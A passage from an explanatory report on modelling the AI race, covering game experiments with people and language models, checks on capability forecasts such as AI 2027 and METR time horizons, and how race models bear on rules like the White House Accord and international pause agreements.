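If these were the only two strategies, Unsafe would be the better choice at 10 percent whatever the rival did. At 60 and 90 percent, the race would be a coordination game, with one equilibrium in which both sides play Safe and another in which both play Unsafe.

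Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always playing Safe is then never an equilibrium. A player who starts with Unsafe and then copies an always-Safe rival stays half a step ahead to the end. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player expects a payoff of about 97, compared with 59 from always playing Safe. At 90 percent, the loser of a race can also expect more than the winner. A player who starts with Safe and then copies an always-Unsafe rival stays half a step behind and expects 16.6, while the winner expects 11.8, because only the winner risks a setback.

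With 10,000 simulated races per pairing, the sampling error is tiny compared with the gap between 97 and 59. None of the four strategies involves chance, so only the length of the race is random, and the exact payoffs could have been calculated without sampling by summing over the possible lengths.

The forecasts also failed because people did not play these strategies. The next table compares the share of Unsafe moves in an evolutionary model with strong imitation, as *Humans Are More Diverse* reconstructs it, with the participants' share from the second round on.

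| Maximum risk | Evolutionary model | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han get a better fit by making imitation almost random. In the fitted version, when a player meets someone who earns 10 more, they copy that person 52 percent of the time, barely above chance. The model then reproduces the small differences between the groups, but mostly through this randomness rather than through strategy.

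The researchers preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. Participants were no safer at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent (the difference was 0.03 standard deviations, opposite to the prediction), and their attitude to risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their moves. Participants played Unsafe more at 10 percent than in the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation, although one figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results and recruited it from a different mix of countries. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Nationality did not significantly predict Unsafe play, but the comparison is weaker than it would have been if participants had been randomly assigned to all three groups at once.

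The paper's main findings come from analyses that the researchers chose afterwards. The clearest is that people are more likely to play Unsafe if their rival did so in the previous round. In the most detailed regression, the odds are about 1.8 times as high, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 65 percent. In the regression that the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds are only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

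The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players chose Safe in the previous round, each step of lead is associated with about 26 percent lower odds of an Unsafe move. This result is just significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. When the player chose Unsafe in the previous round, the same coefficients imply that a lead is associated with about 20 percent *higher* odds. One likely reason is that Unsafe moves are faster, so people who take risks tend to be ahead. The effect of being ahead is hard to separate from a player's habit of taking risks unless the experimenter assigns the lead at random.

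A modeller can still use the experiment's results to replace an equilibrium strategy with a noisy rule, in which a player chooses Unsafe a little more than half the time, and more often after its rival has done so. It is unclear how far such a rule applies to governments, because the participants were playing for a few pounds and a setback in this game harms only the winner.

### Language models in the same race

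Language models can play thousands of games cheaply, which seems to solve the problem of small samples. They can also fill empty seats in games with people. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes open-ended war games in which people play alongside or against simulated characters. The games are meant to test how people and AI work together in intelligence. This purpose, unlike forecasting, does not require the characters to behave like real governments.

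*Humans Are More Diverse* tests how closely language models resemble people by having the models play the same race as the 340 participants. It compares seven models, with 60 players each, over the first five rounds. The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the share of players whose moves most resemble those of a cautious type of player that the study derives from the human data.

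| Player | Unsafe moves, rounds 1–5 | Closest to the cautious human type |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% |
| People | 56% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% |

People differed from each other far more than copies of one model did. The study sorted all the games into eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven. All of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

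GPT-5.4-nano chooses Unsafe almost exactly as often as people do, but its moves depend little on what its rival does. In a statistical model that predicts each player's next move, the rival's last move carries 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. A transparency rule works by letting rivals see and respond to each other's moves, so it would probably appear to do very little if a modeller tested it with GPT-5.4-nano.

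The models also respond differently to risk. As the maximum risk rises from 10 to 90 percent, Gemini 3 Flash's share of Unsafe choices falls from 100 to 54 percent, while GPT-5-nano's stays between 12 and 15 percent. Claude Opus 5 chooses Unsafe nearly every time at low risk and almost never at high risk.

The wording of a prompt can affect a language model's moves more than the rules of the game do. The researchers gave some models a persona with one of six attitudes to risk. Switching from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no correlation with how they played (−0.015). A modeller who tells a language model to act as a cautious president therefore largely determines the result.

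A language model can also make plausible moves without following the game. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with 685 questions about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. Its moves also depended on arbitrary labels. When P stood for Safe and Q for Unsafe, six comparisons showed that the model played differently with a background story than in a plain version of the game, but none showed a difference when the letters were swapped. Larger models may well do better, but the study ran the full set of questions only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it did not verify that the other models understood the race.

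### Why repeated runs of one model are not independent evidence

If a modeller ran 1,000 races with GPT-5-nano in both seats and another 1,000 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one average would be near 17 percent and the other near 83, each accurate to within about two percentage points. Neither interval would come close to the 56 percent for people. Each set of runs would measure very precisely how one model behaves under one prompt, but not how far that behaviour is from a government's.

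In the two-loop procedure, the inner loop repeats runs of one model, and the outer loop varies the model, prompt and persona. The formula for games that share a facilitator applies here too. If half of the variance in how far a run departs from a real government's behaviour comes from the model and prompt, the departures in any two runs that share them have a correlation of 0.5. A thousand such runs then give about as much information as two independent observations, and more runs add almost nothing.

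When the same language model chooses the moves for both sides, they share its tendencies. If it tends to open with a Safe move, both sides will too, and the race will look easier to control than one between rivals who think differently. Using several models helps, but they are trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes about how governments behave. Even if the models agree, a modeller still needs evidence from real decisions to check their choices.

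The same limits apply to simulated crises. In a 2026 tournament, language models played 21 simulated nuclear crises. Even if the games were independent, an outcome that never occurred could still have a probability of up to 13 percent, and that figure would apply to those models with those prompts, not to the leaders of nuclear states. A position paper on such wargames opposes using them for policy without an auditable safety case, which is a written argument that a system is fit for a particular use, backed by evidence that outsiders can check. For a race model, the evidence should at least show that the language model can track the state of the game, that its moves do not depend on the labels, and that the forecast holds when the model and persona change.

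## Fitting the model to evidence and checking its forecasts

The worked example uses invented numbers. A model of the real AI race needs estimates of the average speed of progress, the size of each lead, the strength of the feedback from AI to research, and the risk of an accident. Modellers have some evidence for the first three but very little for the risk of an accident.

### Average speed

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many tests of AI systems into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the best score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. The next month, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167, a jump equal to nearly five months of growth at that rate.

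METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures time horizons instead. A system's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task it can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon doubled about every seven months for most of METR's record. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 for the 50 percent horizon. But METR now calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest systems have reached that limit. Performance on real work may also differ from performance on tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using OpenAI's internal data, that the horizon for real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

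A modeller has to decide how many index points make a stage before converting index growth into an arrival rate. If the index grows by 15 points per year, the rate is 1 per year with 15-point stages and 3 per year with 5-point stages. For a finish 30 points away, the average wait is two years either way, but its standard deviation is 1.4 years with two large stages and 0.8 years with six small ones. The modeller can't tell from the growth rate which stage size is better.

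### The size of a lead

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might surpass humans, the leading American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its domestic rivals. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the real lead at 0 to 2 months. The AI Futures Project also reports that China's best models trail by about 7 months on Epoch's index, close to the 6 months in the scenario. At 15 points a year, 7 months is a gap of about 9 points.

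Release dates are a poor guide to such leads because companies hold systems back for different lengths of time. If laboratory A finishes a system two months before B but tests it for five months, while B releases its own after one month, A looks two months behind. Release dates can also make equally advanced laboratories look unequal. If two such laboratories each release a system every four months and take turns, first place on the index changes hands every two months, and each new system looks two months ahead of its rival. A measured lead of 0 to 2 months is therefore compatible with no real lead.

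Changes in the delay between training and release also distort the measured speed of progress. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal (2025), discusses a rumour that GPT-4 came out seven months after its initial training ended, compared with one month for the later Grok 3. If the delay shrinks from seven months to one, two systems finished 24 months apart come out 18 months apart, and progress looks a third faster than it was. Including unreleased systems can also change the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when METR investigated Anthropic from the inside, adding internal models raised the estimated speed-up in the company's progress since October 2025 from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

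If the worked example represents an American leader and a Chinese follower, a seven-month gap could be modeled as one stage of seven months or two stages of three and a half months each. That choice alone can move the forecast risk of catastrophe from 12.1 to 20 percent, as in the race with 4 and 6 stages.

### Why one history is not enough

To choose the number of stages, the modeller needs to know how irregularly breakthroughs arrive, but there is only one history of AI from which to estimate this. Suppose that history contains six breakthroughs, with an average wait of seven months. If the waits are exponential, the 95 percent interval for the true average runs from 3.6 to 19 months. Even this wide range is valid only if the modeller has the right process and can recognise a breakthrough.

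Epoch's index follows the best system at each moment, and the best of several laboratories varies less than any one of them. If five laboratories' positions vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the leading position has a standard deviation of only 0.67. The index can therefore be smooth even if luck matters a lot to each laboratory, and a race model needs the variation of each laboratory.

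The historical record doesn't include shocks that could have happened but did not, such as a collapse in funding or a discovery that made most of the computing power unnecessary. Modellers can get a rough idea of how common such shocks are from the histories of other technologies, but they have to decide which technologies are similar enough to count.

### Feedback from AI to research

The main evidence for feedback comes from the laboratories' own measures. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The AI Futures Project cites surveys of Anthropic's staff in which the uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is the median for 30 heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the rise may come from the change in method. A METR study found an uplift of only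 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

Coding uplift overstates how much AI speeds up research as a whole. Programmers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, so the AI Futures Project expects a coding uplift of 2 to speed up AI software research by much less than a factor of 2.

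METR's later investigation estimated AI's effect on progress directly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. A race model needs an estimate like this for every player, but METR's covers only Anthropic.

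### Accident risk

Nobody has observed the kind of catastrophe that race models describe, so its frequency cannot be measured. Small accidents are only indirect evidence, since a more capable system could fail in ways that today's systems cannot. Modellers therefore rely on judgment, and their figures differ widely. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent risk for a state that races, while Gan starts from 75 percent.

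In the worked example, a Fast winner has an assumed 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Small changes to that guess alter both the equilibrium and the forecast.

| Assumed risk if the winner was Fast | Equilibrium | Forecast risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Both Fast | 15% |
| 20% | Careful leader, Fast follower | 12.1% |
| 25% | Both Careful | 5% |

The leader switches to Careful when the assumed risk passes about 17.7 percent, and the follower at about 21.3 percent. Assuming that speed is more dangerous therefore leads the model to forecast a safer race, at least across this range. Experts could easily disagree about the risk by ten percentage points, so the modeller should report these switching points alongside the forecast.

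### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project publishes its code and revises its forecasts in public, so its forecasting models are useful for learning how to check a simulation, even though they do not solve a race between players.

The first version accompanied *AI 2027* and forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler method worked as follows:

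1. The 80 percent time horizon starts at 15 minutes, and the program draws the time it takes to double, with a median of 4.5 months.
2. The program draws the shape of growth. In 45 percent of runs the doubling time stays constant, in 45 percent each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and in the remaining 10 percent growth slows.
3. AI speeds up research as it improves, which brings every later date forward.
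4. The run ends some months after the horizon reaches a threshold, which Lifland put at about ten years of human work.

The program draws the uncertain inputs from lognormal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and then computes one smooth path from each draw, with no random breakthroughs. The spread of its forecasts comes entirely from input uncertainty, so the program corresponds to the outer loop of the two-loop procedure.

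### Start with known answers

The first check is to run the program on a case with an exact answer. With 10,000 races between laboratories A and B, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, so A should win between 65.7 and 67.6 percent of them in about 19 batches out of 20. The modeller can then add one feature at a time and compare the results with other exact values, such as the leader's 68.75 percent chance of winning when it has 2 stages left and its rival has 3, or its 52.5 percent chance against a Fast follower. This prevents errors in two features from cancelling out.

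A forecasting model should at least agree with what its makers believe about the past. When titotal ran the original model backwards, it implied that research was now 66 percent faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated AI's effect on algorithmic progress over that period at only 3 to 30 percent.

The error came from how the program filled in the speed of research between two known points. Its median multiplier was about 1.1 at the start and, with Lifland's inputs, 8.5 at the arrival of the superhuman coder, and the program interpolated between them on a logarithmic scale. Halfway, this gives

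√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.1.

Half as far in the other direction, the multiplier is about 0.4, as if AI had once slowed research to less than half its normal speed. Interpolating the amount above 1 avoids this, because AI's contribution then shrinks towards zero in the past. The halfway value becomes

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.9.

The AI Futures Project accepts in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that this was a bug and says that fixing it moves the median date back by about nine months. The group admits that it did not check the model's fit to past time horizons before publication. It also argues that a model should not have to match the past closely, because METR's record is short and noisy and the trend could change. That reasonably limits what the check can prove, but rough data was enough to expose this bug.

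### Then try extreme inputs

A model given an absurd input should produce an absurd result. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date for the superhuman coder was 2035, and the most common date was still the middle of 2026.

The runs in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time are responsible. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

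*T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − *d*).

With *T* at 4.5 months and *d* at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. If we leave out the speed-up from AI research and count 2,000 working hours to a year, the horizon takes about 37 months to grow from 15 minutes to ten years. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, it takes about 45 months, only eight months longer.

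The AI Futures Project replies that users should not change the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker system should also start with a much longer doubling time. By that rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years. That is how the formula should be used, but the program let users change one input without the other. A modeller who draws related inputs independently would create the same impossible combinations without noticing.

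### The time step, the seed and an independent rebuild

The third check is to change the time step and the random seed, neither of which should affect the conclusions. The *AI 2027* program moves forward one day at a time, using the research speed from the start of each day. Because research is accelerating, the program always lags slightly. With Lifland's median inputs, total research speed rises from 1.05 to 4.75 times normal, and the finish is late by about

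½ × ln(4.75/1.05) ≈ 0.75 of a time step.

This is less than a day with daily steps, but more than three weeks with monthly ones.

Rerunning the simulation with a new seed should change the averages by about as much as the standard error predicts. A much wider scatter suggests that the runs are not independent, and identical results suggest that the program isn't using the seed.

Next, someone else should rebuild the model from its written description, without copying the code. Where the two versions disagree, either the code or the description is wrong. A careful reading of the code can find some of the same errors. titotal found that the project's preferred, more complex method did not use the curve fitted to RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters had instead entered their own dates for when AI would match the best human score. A well-known graph that people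 shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model either.

Rebuilding a model can confirm that the code does what its authors intended, but not that they chose the right structure. To test the structure, titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. Both fit the past data about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecast therefore depended mainly on the choice of curve, which the data could not settle.

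The AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit but defends accelerating growth on other grounds. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. The group also argues that skills such as planning and correcting mistakes apply to all long tasks, so extending the horizon from one year to two should be easier than extending it from one minute to two. Both arguments support some acceleration eventually, but they do not show that it has begun or how strong it is. Lifland's intuitions about task difficulty implied a *d* of about 0.93 when he compared hours with weeks, and about 0.7 when he compared weeks with years.

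The successor, the *AI Futures Model* of December 2025, kept the formula with a median *d* of 0.92. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters instead of 33, partly because complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions. It warns that changing *d* alone could move the AI Futures Model's date for an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2049. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

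In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the reliance on time horizons a huge weakness, partly because people disagree so strongly about acceleration. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift. In a simple version of their method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate, so the wait is

doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1)/(uplift now − 1)).

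Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. These give 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months from August 2026. The table changes one input at a time, using other figures from the update.

| Inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
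| Current uplift of 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | September 2028 |

The forecast now depends little on the required uplift, which nobody can observe yet. Its uncertainty comes mainly from the current uplift, which companies can measure. This is an improvement over a model that depends on the difficulty of tasks lasting many years.

The project also extrapolated time horizons and company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo says this makes him slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Agreement with a model built by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

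### Comparing dated forecasts with events

The last check is to record forecasts with dates and score them later. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is

(*p* − outcome)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe.

The original time-horizon model gave about a 55 percent chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027. After corrections, it gave about 30 percent. If the coder arrives by then, the original forecast will have a Brier score of 0.20 and the corrected one 0.49, where lower is better. Otherwise, the scores will be 0.30 and 0.09. One event cannot show which model is better, because unlikely events sometimes happen. If the true probability of such events were 30 percent, a modeller would need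 about 50 independent ones before the difference in average scores was clearly larger than chance would explain. Forecasts from a single AI race are rarely independent, since one unexpected discovery can make all of them wrong.

The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* differently, by estimating how fast the world is moving along the scenario's path. The AI Futures Project put the pace of quantitative progress in 2025 at about 65 percent. The predictions did not all miss in the same direction:

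- Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, reached 74.5 percent by the middle of the year, well short of the predicted 85.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The 80 percent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph published with it, which contained an error.

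The overall figure depends on how the grader combines the predictions. The 65 percent comes from averaging within categories first. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75 percent, but seven of them concern computing power, which the group did not want to count so heavily. In August 2026, after replacing some old predictions, the group estimated 70 to 90 percent and used about 75 percent for its projections.

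The group's forecasts moved much more than these grades.

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median August 2027 (time-horizon model, Lifland's inputs) |
| After corrections to that model | Superhuman coder | Median November 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
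| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

The April 2026 change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely year, though its authors' medians were somewhat later. The milestones also changed, which makes the forecasting record harder to score. A superhuman AI researcher is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, since a company would prefer it to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

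The last revision followed METR's investigation of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, the acceleration from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, even though the broader set of measures was behind the scenario in August. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, and notes that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates greatly. Naam's evidence from OpenAI suggests a slower path. The disagreement is partly about which measurement to trust, and finding that progress is at 65 or 75 percent of one scenario's pace does not settle it. That percentage also does not show whether the group's probabilities are well calibrated, so the Brier score is still worth calculating as the deadlines pass.

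### What a good capability forecast leaves untested

Accurate forecasts of test scores do not guarantee accurate forecasts of milestones. As Epoch AI points out in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people can expect the same scores but disagree about when AI will match humans, because they disagree about how much the scores mean.

Forecasting the players' moves is a separate problem. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government starts taking the race seriously in mid-2026, merges the country's AI projects, and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The AI Futures Project found no sign of this by August, although its forecast of the gap between Chinese and American models was roughly right. The leading company in the scenario also raises its security to a level that the group believed neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reached.

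Payoffs are harder to test because nobody observes them directly. Suppose a modeller sees the follower in the worked example go Fast against a Careful leader. With the other inputs fixed, this implies only that losing to a safe winner is worth less than about 54 to the follower. One of those inputs, the accident risk, is itself a guess, and a greater fear of losing can produce the same behaviour as a smaller fear of accidents.

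A model can forecast progress perfectly and still leave the effect of a policy unknown. Suppose a company makes 1.5 breakthroughs a year. It could be a Fast company that would make 1 a year if it were Careful, or a Careful company that is good at research. Both explanations fit the record and give the same forecast as long as nothing changes. But a rule that forces every company to be Careful would slow this company by a third if the first explanation is right, and have no effect on it if the second is right.

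The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow development, no one will be able to test those forecasts directly. A modeller who wants evidence about policy needs a different kind of forecast, such as how much longer companies will test their systems after a new rule takes effect, compared with similar companies the rule does not cover.

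## What a simulation result justifies in a governance decision

A regulator can sensibly use a race model that has no forecasting record if the decision depends on only a modest claim from the model. The table ranks five kinds of claim from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | What it requires | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism is possible | One consistent model in which it operates, and a correct program | A follower that speeds up can push a Careful leader into going Fast |
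| An argument is inconsistent | A case that satisfies the argument's premises but not its conclusion | "If speed is more dangerous, the race is more dangerous" fails, because raising a Fast winner's risk from 15 to 25 percent lowers the forecast risk from 15 to 5 percent |
| One policy beats another under stated assumptions | Strategies solved separately under each policy, and a difference clearly larger than the sampling error | A rule that forces both players to be Careful cuts the risk from 12.1 to 5 percent |
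| A ranking survives many assumptions | The same comparison across wide ranges of inputs and several model structures | The rule is worth its cost in some versions of the race and not in others |
| An outcome has a stated probability | Evidence for the inputs and the players' behaviour, and a record of accurate forecasts | Nothing, because the numbers are invented |

The first two claims can change a decision on their own. Marsh observes in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that some proposals look great at first but fail when traced through a scenario. A single scenario can expose such a failure, just as one wargame session can show that a move is possible. RAND's 2025 game shows that a shared cost can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, even if its payoffs differ from the real ones. But a possible mechanism may be too weak to matter, and no model of the AI race has the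 forecasting record that the last claim requires.

### A binding rule in the worked example

Suppose a regulator can force both players to be Careful. The table compares the equilibrium without the rule to the outcome with it, for players who commit to a speed at the start.

| Stages left (leader, follower) | Risk without the rule | Risk with the rule | Leader's gain | Follower's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
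| 1 and 1 | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 12.1% | 5% | 11.3 | −0.6 |
| 4 and 6 | 20% | 5% | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| 20 and 30 | 20% | 5% | 14.4 | 8.1 |

In the one-stage race, both players are Careful even without the rule. In the two longest races, the rule frees them from a prisoner's dilemma and both gain. With 2 or 3 stages left, the follower loses 0.6 because it can no longer use extra speed to catch up.

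That loss is small, but it determines whether the follower would accept the rule voluntarily. It is also the hardest figure in the table to estimate. Once the modeller knows the players' strategies, 1,000 independent runs per option are enough to estimate the cut in risk to within about 2.4 percentage points. A 90 percent chance of detecting the follower's loss requires about 52,500 runs per option.

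The leader could also promise the follower 54 instead of 50 after a safe win, taking the difference from its own prize. Careful would then narrowly become the follower's best choice, even without a rule. The leader's expected payoff would be 77.5, compared with 68.9 if the follower goes Fast.

A regulator who promised that the rule would benefit both sides would be wrong in the race with 2 and 3 stages left. The rule does not hurt the leader in any of the four races. It does not raise the risk in any of them either, but only because the model does not allow a risk below 5 percent. No number of runs could have produced a counterexample, so this result is not evidence about real rules.

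The benefit also shrinks if players can react during the race. In that case, with 2 and 3 stages left, the risk without the rule is 6.6 percent, and the rule lowers it by only 1.6 percentage points.

Enforcement matters most in the long race. If the leader obeys the rule and the follower secretly goes Fast with 20 and 30 stages left, the leader expects 67.9, less than the 77.0 it would expect with no rule. A leader that cannot check on the follower therefore has good reason to reject a rule that would benefit both.

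### Three laboratories and a common rule

Gan models a similar rule for three laboratories. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout the takeoff period. During this period, Gan's capability index rises from 0 to 1, the level at which AI surpasses human scientists. Under a common rule, all three laboratories use the same share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

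| | Racing | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power spent on capability research | 50% | 0.06% |
| Length of the takeoff period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 6% |

The result depends on how much safety a month of delay buys. Gan measures this by the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly chance of catastrophe added up over the takeoff period. Laboratories slow down until the value of another month has fallen to a threshold. Under the common rule, the threshold is the monthly discount rate *r*. For each of *N* racing laboratories, it is

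*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *κ* is the strength of competition and *π* is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. The second term is what a laboratory gains by taking the prize from its rivals. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the racing threshold is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

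Every figure in the racing column is an input. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example" and calls both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe highly uncertain. Gan fitted *κ* to the assumed 50 percent research share, so he built the laboratories' 18-month finish into the model.

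The 69-month result also depends on an estimate from the AI Futures Project, which suggests that a regime of independent risk assessments might reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause during which computing power does not grow. He uses it to set the rate at which safety research reduces danger in his model, about 8 percent of the remaining danger each month. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only lengthen the exposure to dangerous AI, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

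The strength of competition matters just as much. If competition were half as strong, racing laboratories would spend 8 percent of their computing power on capability research and finish in 29 months, with a 49 percent risk. If it were twice as strong, they would spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and finish in under 15 months.

For some inputs, no strength of competition makes 50 percent an equilibrium. This happens if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, which is within the range of median forecasts Gan cites (9 to 18 months). It also happens if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. A month of delay is then worth less than 0.75 percent, so the laboratories would spend more than half their computing power on research even without competing for a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, but he expects the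 risk of a full-speed takeoff to be higher.

The lower limit suggests that laboratories might race because they think the danger is small, rather than because the prize is large. A laboratory that puts the risk near 12 percent would choose the same 50 percent share even without competition. Gan's argument that competition drives the race therefore works only for someone who accepts the high estimate of risk and believes that the laboratories accept it too. Otherwise, better evidence of danger might slow them even if competition stayed the same.

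Gan also runs the model with a 25 percent risk at full speed and refits it so that racing still takes 18 months. The common rule then sets the research share at 0.72 percent, which by his formula gives a takeoff period of about 48 months. The rule lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, a cut of 21 percentage points instead of 69. In both versions, a common rule would be much slower and safer than racing, but the length of the delay and the size of the benefit differ.

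A government should not treat the 69 months as a recommendation, because the laboratories' payoffs leave out their revenue during the takeoff period and any benefit to customers, so waiting lowers those payoffs little. If the common rule may delay arrival by at most a year, the best share is 7.7 percent, the takeoff period lasts 30 months, and the risk is still 47 percent.

### Whether the White House Accord slows the race

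On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company commits to internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

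Gan concludes that the Accord does not slow the race in his model. This follows directly from his setup, in which laboratories choose only their research share and the Accord does not restrict it. The calculation also estimates how much audits could reduce the risk by increasing safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the racers would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but under a common rule with the same safety share it would be 4 percent.

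But audits could also slow a company directly. The Accord requires companies to fix the problems that auditors find, and a company might stop training for three months to do so. Gan's model has no such delays, and he says that it does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work. The model supports the claim that companies have no new reason to slow down if an agreement changes neither their speed nor their reward for speed, but it cannot support a forecast that the Accord will have no effect on speed.

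### How long an agreement between countries can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause. In its scenario, the follower is six months behind the leader. Both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes research moves faster the later it starts. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. The leader has to discover the cheating before the follower catches up.

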